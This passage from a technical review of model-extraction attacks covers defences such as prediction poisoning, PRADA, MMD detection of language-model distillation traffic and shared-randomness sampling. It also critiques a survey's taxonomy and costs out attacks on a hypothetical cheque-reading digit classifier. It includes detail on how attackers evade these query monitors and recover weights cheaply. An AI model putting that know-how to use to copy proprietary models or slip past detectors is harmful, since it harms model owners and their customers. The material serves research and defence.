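With a 20% share the label is still right, but with 50% the service calls a cat a rabbit.

On handwritten digits, the defence cut the accuracy of a *Knockoff Nets* copy from 99.1% to 69.8%, while the service's accuracy fell by less than one point. On bird images, the copy's accuracy fell from 65.1% to 41.9% and the service's fell by two points.

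These figures understate the harm to honest customers. Getting the digit copy below 80% required changing the returned probabilities by an average total of 0.95, out of a maximum of 2. A change that large can turn a probability of 0.99 into one barely above 0.5. The predicted label stays the same, but a customer who uses the probabilities to decide which cases a person should check gets badly wrong numbers.

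Training a copy only on labels also avoids much of the damage. Such copies recovered most or all of their original accuracy against versions of the defence that never change the top label, but a CIFAR-10 copy still lost nine points against the full version. *D-ADD* concludes that label-preserving changes offer almost no protection against label-only copying, and *Isolation and Induction* (2023) makes the same criticism of an earlier label-preserving method.

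Later defences tried to improve the trade-off. *How to Steer Your Adversary* (2022) replaces the search for **ỹ**, which it calls heuristic, with a provably optimal algorithm for a related objective. *Defending Against Model Stealing Attacks with Adaptive Misinformation* (2019) proposes giving false answers mainly to inputs unlike the training data. In tests reported in *Black-Box Dissector* (2021), three strengths of this defence lowered a CIFAR-10 classifier's own accuracy from 91.56% to 91.23%, 89.10% and 85.14%. The paper also presents a label-only attack that it says can evade both this defence and prediction poisoning.

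### Monitoring distances between queries

PRADA, the defence proposed by Juuti and colleagues, looks for patterns across one customer's queries. For each new input, it measures the distance to the nearest earlier input with the same predicted class, using only some past queries to save memory. Once it has more than 100 distances, it discards outliers and calculates the Shapiro–Wilk statistic, which is close to 1 when values follow a bell curve. It raises an alarm if the statistic is below a chosen threshold.

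The method assumes that distances between honest users' queries roughly follow a bell curve. Synthetic images made by altering earlier ones in fixed steps break this pattern, because the distances between them cluster around a few values. The table shows how many queries each attack sent before the method raised an alarm.

| Attack | Digits, threshold 0.96 | Traffic signs, threshold 0.87 | Traffic signs, threshold 0.94 |
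|---|---|---|---|
| Papernot's method | 120 | 430 | 430 |
| Tramèr's search near the boundary | 5,560 | 5,020 | 5,020 |
| Altered towards random classes | 130 | missed | 440 |
| Random colour changes | – | 550 | 440 |
| False alarms | 0% | 0% | 0.1% |

Papernot's method first queries real images, 100 for digits and 430 for signs, so PRADA detected it almost as soon as the synthetic queries began. But the 0.1% false-alarm rate does not cover one realistic kind of honest traffic. A car approaching a road sign photographs it many times, so the distances between images are small within each series and large between signs. At the higher threshold, these series set off many false alarms.

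Attacks with real photographs are harder to spot. *D-ADD* simulated *Knockoff Nets* by sending clothing images to a digit classifier and CIFAR-100 images to a CIFAR-10 classifier. It concludes that PRADA is unsuitable for detecting this attack or attacks that generate their own images, such as the one by Truong and colleagues. Juuti and colleagues estimate that an attacker who knew every detail of PRADA would need at least three to ten extra queries for each useful one to avoid an alarm.

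PRADA also starts too late for the shortest attacks, such as solving for a small logistic regression or questioning a model with kennen-o.

### Monitoring language-model traffic

*An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (Liu, Guo and Dong, 2026) compares a whole batch of text queries with past honest traffic. Like LLMmap, the detector uses an embedding model to turn text into numbers. It then calculates the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) between the new batch and the honest traffic. The squared MMD is the average similarity within the new batch, plus the average within the honest traffic, minus twice the average between them. If these averages are 0.6, 0.5 and 0.3, the result is 0.5. If the new batch and the honest traffic come from the same source, all three averages should be about equal and the result close to zero.

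The provider sets the alarm threshold by comparing honest batches with one another, and so needs no examples of attacks. The researchers tested batches of 1,500 queries from 14 pairings of attack and honest traffic. They also adapted PRADA to the same set-up and tested Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far queries lie from the centre of honest traffic.

| Detector | False alarms | Caught, 5% attack queries | Caught, 10% | Caught, 100% |
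|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMD | 0.3% | 59.0% | 93.7% | 100% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 14.2% | 70.5% | 83.2% | 100% |
| PRADA, adapted | 7.3% | 18.9% | 25.4% | 77.8% |

In its original form, PRADA flagged 51.6% of honest users and 49.0% of attackers, so its assumption about distances doesn't carry over to text.

MMD needs large batches. In a test on five of the pairings, when 5% of the queries in a batch were attacks, it caught 74.4% of 1,500-query batches but only 1.2% of 100-query batches. It also needs clean reference traffic. When attack queries made up 5% of the supposedly honest reference set, false alarms rose to 62.7%. Redesigning an attack on a sentiment classifier to resemble honest traffic lowered detection at the 5% level from 84% to 70%, but also lowered the copy's accuracy from 76.38% to 67.43%.

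The honest traffic in these tests came mostly from the target's narrow task, such as classifying film reviews. A general chatbot receives far more varied requests, which could hide an attack or cause more false alarms. Even with a false alarm rate of 0.3%, a provider that checked 10,000 honest batches a day would get 30 false alarms. Anthropic's figures for the fall in harvesting don't establish how well monitoring works in practice.

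### Sharing randomness between accounts

Monitoring individual accounts is less useful when a distiller spreads its queries over hundreds of them. *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (Diao, Gai and colleagues, 2026) proposes making the extra accounts less valuable without changing the quality of any account's answers.

A language model chooses tokens using random numbers generated from a starting value called a seed. Normally each request gets a fresh seed. The new method sorts prompts into buckets by meaning and derives the seed from the bucket and the number of times that account has used it. If two accounts each send their third question about quadratic equations, both requests get the same seed, so identical questions receive identical answers and similar questions tend to receive similar ones. An account's third and fourth questions get different seeds, so a customer with one account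 sees the usual variety.

If there were no prompts, *K* accounts that each made *T* requests would collect only *T* different answers instead of *KT*. The bound on the gap between the student's error on its training data and its error on new data would then shrink in proportion to 1/√*T* rather than 1/√(*KT*), which makes it about seven times larger for 50 accounts. With prompts, the bound is proportional to 1/√(*NT*), where *N* is the number of buckets the task uses, plus an error term for differences between prompts in the same bucket. The theorem therefore predicts a benefit only when the task uses far fewer buckets than the distiller has accounts.

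The researchers trained three student models on answers from a large Qwen model. The table shows the percentage of test problems each student solved.

| Test | Student | Before distillation | Ordinary answers | Shared randomness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | Llama-3.1-8B | 43.59 | 73.39 | 62.72 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | DeepSeek-Math-7B | 23.70 | 73.16 | 60.13 |
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | Llama-3.1-8B | 13.54 | 28.18 | 22.47 |
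| Competition mathematics (MATH) | DeepSeek-Math-7B | 6.20 | 32.66 | 27.57 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | Qwen2.5-7B | 56.70 | 71.95 | 65.20 |

Every student still improved, so the method reduces the benefit of distillation but doesn't prevent it. The paper's text gives Llama's gain on GSM8K under the defence as 11.2 points, but the reported scores differ by 19.1. The experiments are also far from the theorem's favourable case of few buckets and many accounts, since they used 7,500 or 20,000 buckets and only ten wordings of each prompt. They show that less varied answers make worse training data, but not that the predicted saving holds at scale.

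In a test with image generators, fully sharing the randomness raised a measure of distance from real photographs (lower is better) from 8.50 to 29.8. With a sharing strength of 0.7 and the right bucket chosen about 70% of the time, the distance rose only to 9.20.

The defence does nothing against a distiller with one account, and it weakens as the distiller's questions cover more subjects. Diao and colleagues acknowledge that someone who worked out the buckets could weaken it further, and that researchers who evaluate a model from many accounts would get less varied answers. They switched off the teacher's reasoning mode, so the results don't cover the reasoning traces that distillers reportedly value most.

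### Proof after the fact

A watermark is a hidden signal that helps an owner show where a copy came from. An owner might train a digit classifier to label a 7 as a 2 whenever the image has a small square in the corner, then test a suspect model on such images. The test works if the thief copied the weight file. But a thief who trains a substitute may never send an image with the square, so the copy may never learn that response. *How to Steer Your Adversary* notes that watermarks against this kind of theft need a different design.

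One solution is to put the signal in the ordinary answers. Diao and colleagues cite work from 2024 showing that a student model trained on watermarked text keeps statistical traces of the watermark, even if that text is a small part of its training data. They add that most such schemes alter the model's outputs and none stops the copying. Fingerprinting usually relies on traits a model already has, such as the ellipse on which a language model's outputs lie, though some researchers also call deliberately added signals fingerprints.

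### Defences against each family

Oliynyk and colleagues knew of no work that comprehensively compared defences, and most papers test them only against substitute training. In this table, "expected" marks a conclusion drawn from how the methods work rather than from an experiment.

| Defence | Equation solving | Substitute training | Metamodels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 20 to 100 times the queries for simple models; blocks path-finding | Small loss with few classes, up to 23.4 points with many | kennen-o near chance; kennen-i still works |
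| Rounding | Weak against softmax models; expected to stop recovery of deep networks from numerical outputs | Little effect expected | Untested |
| Prediction poisoning | Expected to corrupt the equations | Strong against copies trained on probabilities, weaker against label-only copies | Untested |
| PRADA | Expected to start too late for small models | Catches many synthetic images, unsuitable for public photographs | Expected to start too late |
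| MMD on text traffic | Untested | Catches undiluted attacks, 59% of batches with 5% attack queries | Expected to miss LLMmap's eight queries |
| Shared randomness | No effect expected | Smaller gains for distillers with many accounts | No effect expected on one account |
| Watermarking | An exact copy should keep the mark | The copy keeps it only if the training answers carry it | No copy to test |

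## Which family fits which target, and does the division hold?

The survey that named the three families, *Towards Security Threats of Deep Learning Systems*, drew on 245 publications on neural network attacks and defences. It classed eight papers as model extraction and concluded that substitute training was the dominant method, with "manifold advantages". Later surveys kept the three names and added others. But the survey misdescribes some of the eight papers, and its main comparison between the families depends on one of these mistakes.

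### The eight papers

The survey sorts the papers by what the attacker wants. Two are by Papernot and colleagues, who copied several types of classifier in the second.

| Information sought | Paper | Family | "Recovery rate" | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | Tramèr and colleagues | equation solving | 99% for simple models, 90% for neural networks | 108,200 |
| Hyperparameter | Wang and Gong | equation solving | 99% | 200 |
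| Architecture | Oh and colleagues | metamodel | 88% | 500 |
| Decision boundary | Papernot and colleagues | substitute | 84% | 800 |
| Decision boundary | Papernot and colleagues, second paper | substitute | 61% to 89% | 800 |
| Decision boundary | Juuti and colleagues | substitute | 91% | 300 |
| Behaviour | Correia-Silva and colleagues | substitute | 98% | – |
| Behaviour | Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz | substitute | 98% | 60,000 |

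Five of the eight papers train substitutes. That is a small sample, but the much larger review by Oliynyk and colleagues shows the same preference. Its table of query-based attacks lists 50 papers under substitute training and ten under all other methods, with three papers in both groups. Substitute training is the most popular method, but not necessarily the best one for a given target.

The recovery rates aren't comparable because they appear to measure different things. The 84% for Papernot and colleagues matches the share of their adversarial examples that fooled a target. The 88% for Oh and colleagues matches kennen-io's accuracy on one attribute, the activation function, but its average over twelve attributes was 80.1%. The 98% for Correia-Silva and colleagues is close to their object classifier's accuracy divided by the target's.

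The figure of 200 queries for Wang and Gong is also misleading. Their equations come from the training data and the trained weights, not from many queries, as the survey describes. An attacker needs queries only if they have to steal the weights first.

### A formula that runs backwards

The survey defines a substitute as a model *F*ˢ with *y* = *F*ˢ(*x*), where *x* is a query and *y* is the target's output. It defines a metamodel as the reverse, *x* = *F*ᵐ(*y*), a model that predicts the query from the output it produced.

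An attacker has no use for such a model, having chosen the inputs in the first place. What kennen predicts is an attribute *a* of the target, such as its activation function:

*a* = *F*ᵐ(*f*(*x*₁), …, *f*(*x*ₙ))

Here *f* is the target and *x*₁ to *x*ₙ are the queries. The survey describes this correctly in a later passage on stealing architectures, so the formula may be a mistake. The formula better fits model inversion, where an attacker tries to reconstruct training data from outputs. In their 2025 survey, Zhao and colleagues correct it so that training compares the metamodel's prediction with the target's architecture.

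### Where the 108,200 queries came from

The survey bases its case for substitutes on its claim that equation solving needs more than 100,000 queries to attack a deep network, while a substitute needs only 300.

In the paper by Tramèr and colleagues, 108,200 is the average number of queries in an experiment without any equation solving. The service returned only labels, so the researchers trained a new network of the same design on those labels. They allowed 100 queries per parameter, which means that the target networks had 1,082 parameters on average. The copies agreed with their targets on 99.16% of test inputs. (The paper prints this figure under its symbol for test error, but an error that high would make the copies useless.)

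When the service returned probabilities, the same researchers needed only 5,410 queries on average, or five per parameter, and 11,125 for their largest network. The survey therefore overstates the number of queries needed for equation solving by a factor of about twenty. Its figure comes from what Oliynyk and colleagues class as substitute training.

Other entries in the same row have a similar problem. The survey lists a 99% recovery rate for equation solving on support vector machines and decision trees. But support vector machines return no probabilities to write equations with, and Tramèr and colleagues attacked trees by path-finding. The survey's 90% for neural networks is below the lowest agreement rate in Tramèr and colleagues' table of equation-solving results, which is 94.32%.

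The figure of 300 queries for a substitute is also doubtful. Oliynyk and colleagues list 102,000 queries for a copy by Juuti and colleagues that reached 97.9% fidelity, and 6,400 for one judged by its adversarial examples. Even if 300 queries were enough, they would produce a rough copy for planning attacks, whereas 11,125 queries produced a nearly exact one.

A fair comparison holds the target, the outputs and the goal constant. Tramèr and colleagues came close to this by attacking one softmax model in two ways. Fitting a flexible network took ten times as many queries as solving for the parameters and gave a worse copy. If the attacker knows the model's type and can see its probabilities, equation solving works much better than fitting a network on small models.

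### Deep networks after 2019

The survey also describes equation solving as hardly applicable to non-linear deep learning models. That was reasonable in 2019, when published attacks on weights covered networks with at most one hidden layer. From 2020 onwards, Carlini and others recovered deeper ReLU networks by solving linear systems at the points where a ReLU switches on or off, and later work did the same for small networks using only output labels.

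The complaint about queries applies much more to these newer attacks than to the 2016 attack. Liu and colleagues used 300 million queries on a digit classifier with 6,728 weights, or about 45,000 per weight. The survey's practical advice to train a substitute when the network is large still holds, because no one has recovered all the weights of a production-scale network from its outputs.

### Where solving turns into training

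Tramèr and colleagues' attack on neural networks is hard to classify because they wrote a system of equations but solved it with stochastic gradient descent, the usual way to train a network. They ran it for up to 1,000 passes through the data, which took 1.5 to 3.25 minutes on a laptop for the 2,225-parameter network.

Their label-only experiment did much the same thing with labels instead of probabilities. Oliynyk and colleagues nevertheless classify one experiment as equation solving and the other as substitute training, while Jagielski and colleagues classify both as learning.

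Tramèr and colleagues' distinction between "proper" and "improper" extraction only partly separates equation solving from substitute training. An extraction is proper if the copy belongs to the same class of model as the target, and improper if it doesn't. Their own attacks are mostly proper, and they describe the substitutes of Papernot and colleagues as improper. But Correia-Silva and colleagues trained a substitute with the target's architecture in *Copycat CNN*, and this rule would wrongly classify their attack as equation solving.

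A more useful test is whether the method is bound to recover the target's parameters, apart from harmless symmetries, once it has enough precise answers. The attacks on logistic and softmax regression pass, but the attack on neural networks does not, because its optimiser can settle in a local minimum. It therefore counts as training, which is how Jagielski and colleagues classify it. However, they put the attack on logistic regression in the same row, although it needs no training.

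Other attacks explicitly combine equation solving with substitute training. For example, the hybrid attack by Jagielski and colleagues solves for the weights of one layer and trains the next.

### Other ways to divide the field

Jagielski and colleagues classify attacks mainly by goal: functional equivalence, fidelity or task accuracy. The goal partly predicts the method. Functionally equivalent copies usually require a technique designed for one type of model, while the other two goals allow general training methods. One exception is Chandrasekaran and colleagues' active-learning attack, which aims for functional equivalence on linear models. The scheme also has no category for metamodels, and Jagielski and colleagues don't list kennen in their table of existing attacks.

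Oliynyk and colleagues classify attacks by goal, method and type of target together. They distinguish exact properties from approximate behaviour, then divide behaviour into copies that are as good as the target and copies whose answers are consistent with the target's. They list six methods: the original three, Lowd and Meek's search for the boundary of a linear classifier, path-finding for trees, and the recovery of ReLU networks from their bends. Path-finding gives decision trees a category that describes how the attack works, which they previously lacked.

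Their rule for assigning goals is weaker because it depends on which metrics a paper reports, and reporting a second metric doesn't change the attacker's aim. A paper that reports accuracy goes under "level of effectiveness", one that reports fidelity or adversarial transfer goes under "prediction consistency", and one that reports both goes under both. They also describe kennen as the only query-based attack that reveals a target's architecture, although their own table lists Rolnick and Kording's recovery attack as doing the same. A later attack also learned an architectural attribute without a metamodel when it found the hidden sizes of OpenAI's models.

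Zhao and colleagues divide query-based attacks into five types, adding recovery and explanation-guided attacks to the original three. An explanation-guided attack uses the explanations a service returns for its decisions, such as gradients or counterfactuals. This type is defined by the information the attacker has, not by how the attacker uses it. MEGEX, for example, adds gradient explanations to the substitute attack by Truong and colleagues. According to figures Oliynyk and colleagues collected, this raised the copy's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 88.1% to 92.3% with the same 20 million queries. Milli and colleagues instead used gradients to solve for weights. Zhao and colleagues credit Milli's group with the foundations of both recovery and explanation-guided attacks.

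Besides query-based attacks, the 2025 survey has separate classes for data-driven, gradient-based and side-channel attacks, and for attacks on particular kinds of data. Many attacks fit several of these classes. The survey lists MAZE under substitute training, data-free attacks and gradient estimation. It lists *Knockoff Nets* under substitute training and under two contradictory data categories, one for data from the target's domain and one for data from outside it.

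The survey also makes recovery look infeasible by misstating two numbers. It says a model with 2¹⁰ parameters typically requires 3¹² (531,441) queries per parameter, or about 544 million in total. Oliynyk and colleagues give 312 queries per parameter for a model with 210 parameters, or about 66,000 in total. Someone evidently turned 210 and 312 into powers.

The three families still work as names for methods if equation solving includes the recovery of ReLU networks and the linear algebra used on language models. They leave out path-finding and the counterfactual attack on trees, which are searches. They also leave out cases where a developer has a language model grade a student model's answers, because the student isn't being trained to imitate the grader. Knowing an attack's family helps little in judging the threat unless the reader also knows the attacker's goal and the outputs the service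 returned.

### The families side by side

The table separates simple models from ReLU networks because attacks on them have very different requirements and limits. The figures come from different experiments, so they show what researchers have achieved with each method but don't rank the methods on a single target.

| | Equation solving, simple models | Recovery of ReLU networks | Substitute training | Metamodels |
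|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the attacker gets | Parameters, or the differences that determine the outputs | Weights, up to rescaling and reordering | Similar behaviour | A list of attributes, or a model's name |
| Prior knowledge | Model type and input features | Usually the architecture | Suitable inputs; a pretrained network helps | The range of likely designs; similar training data |
| Outputs needed | Precise probabilities | Precise scores; labels for some small networks | Labels are often enough | Probabilities or rankings; labels with specially made images; text for language models |
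| Queries | 41 on average for logistic regression, 260 for multiclass models | 66,000 to 930 million | 250 to 30 million | 8 to several hundred |
| Computing cost | Seconds for most models, 10 hours for the largest | Under an hour to about 20 hours | At least one training run | 40 GPU-days for 10,000 digit classifiers |
| Largest target shown | 412,160 parameters | About 100,000 parameters with one hidden layer; eight hidden layers of 8 neurons | About 345 million parameters (BERT) | Digit classifiers for detailed attributes; a 70-billion-parameter language model for its name |
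| Fidelity | 100% on tested inputs for most | 99.98% to 100% with one hidden layer; incomplete for deep networks | Up to about 98% on natural inputs, much lower on unusual ones | No copy to test; 80.1% of attributes right |
| Main failure | Labels only, or an unknown conversion of inputs | Depth and rounding | Unsuitable inputs; the target's mistakes are hard to copy | Designs or data missing from the training collection |

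Oliynyk and colleagues estimated the BERT figure. They also compare attacks by queries per parameter, though they warn against comparing different types of target this way. Equation solving takes one to four queries per parameter on most of its targets, the early recovery attacks take between 12 and 312, and most substitutes take a small fraction of one. Ten queries per parameter is affordable for a model with 1,000 parameters, but for the 193-million-parameter image classifier it would mean 1.93 billion queries, which would cost $965,000 at Google's minimum price in 2016.

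### A digit reader attacked in three ways

Suppose a service reads handwritten digits on cheques. It accepts images of 28 by 28 pixels, returns ten precise probabilities, and charges $0.50 per 1,000 queries. The hidden model has one layer of 32 ReLU neurons, so it has 25,450 weights and biases, with 784 × 32 + 32 in the first layer and 32 × 10 + 10 in the last.

An attacker who wants the weights begins by taking logarithms, which turn the probabilities into differences between logits. Each logit consists of straight pieces joined at bends, so the difference between two logits does too, and the attacker can look for its bends. For a network of this size, the direct attack by Jagielski and colleagues took 300,000 queries, which would cost $150 here, and matched the target on every test image. Fitting all the weights at once, with five queries per parameter as in 2016, would take 127,250 queries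 and cost $64. No one has shown that this works on a network more than ten times the size of the largest one Tramèr and colleagues tried.

To train a substitute, the attacker needs images but doesn't need to know about the ReLUs. *Knockoff Nets* produced a digit classifier with 99.1% accuracy from 50,000 queries, which would cost $25. A thief who wants to sell a rival service could stop training even earlier. Oliynyk and colleagues describe a scheme by Aarts and colleagues in which the substitute answers the queries it is confident about and passes the rest to the target. The thief pays for the queries passed on but can still make a profit.

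A forger who wants to alter a 1 so that the service reads it as a 7 can often manage with a mediocre substitute, but spending the extra $125 to get the weights gives them a far more reliable copy to practice on.

To use a metamodel, the attacker would first have to train a collection of digit classifiers. At five minutes each, 1,000 classifiers take about three and a half days on one GPU. Sending 100 queries to the target would then cost five cents. The result might be "ReLU, one hidden layer, no dropout", which describes the target's design but doesn't give the attacker a model that can read the digits on a cheque.

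### Using a guess at the architecture

That list could still help with the other two attacks. If the metamodel were as accurate as kennen-io and its errors were independent, it would get both the activation function and the number of fully connected layers right in 71% of cases.

The attacker can check the guess with a method that Tramèr and colleagues used on Amazon's service and call extract-and-test. The attacker solves for the weights under the most likely design, tests the copy on answers kept aside, and tries the next design if the copy fails. When the queries don't depend on earlier results, the attacker can reuse one set of answers for every attempt, so a wrong guess wastes computing time but no money. A poor match doesn't prove the guess wrong, though, because the optimiser may have failed on the right design.

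The metamodel adds little for the cheque reader. The bends already show that the network uses ReLUs or something similar, and because there is only one hidden layer, the number of different weight directions gives the number of neurons. A metamodel's prediction of the architecture would be more useful for a deep network, where bends from all the layers mix. But the recovery attacks need the exact width of each layer, which kennen doesn't predict. The closest attribute it predicts is the number of parameters, in eight broad ranges, and kennen-io chose the right range only 45.2% of the time.

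A substitute needs only a rough guess at the target's architecture, and even that guess may not matter much. Li and colleagues found that a copy with an inferred architecture beat one with a random architecture, but they didn't test a sensible default. Behzadan and Hsu combined inference and imitation in a related way against reinforcement-learning agents, programs that learn by trial and error which actions earn rewards. According to Oliynyk and colleagues, Behzadan and Hsu first trained a network to predict, from an agent's sequence of actions, which family of algorithms had trained it, then trained a substitute to imitate the agent.

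The families can also form a longer chain. Oliynyk and colleagues point out that an attacker with only black-box access would have to steal the architecture, then the weights, before using Wang and Gong's method to find the regularisation strength. The attacker would also need the owner's training data, so few outsiders could complete the chain.

A metamodel such as LLMmap saves an attacker the most work when it identifies a model that anyone can download. If the owner hasn't fine-tuned that model, the attacker can get every weight without solving equations or training a substitute.
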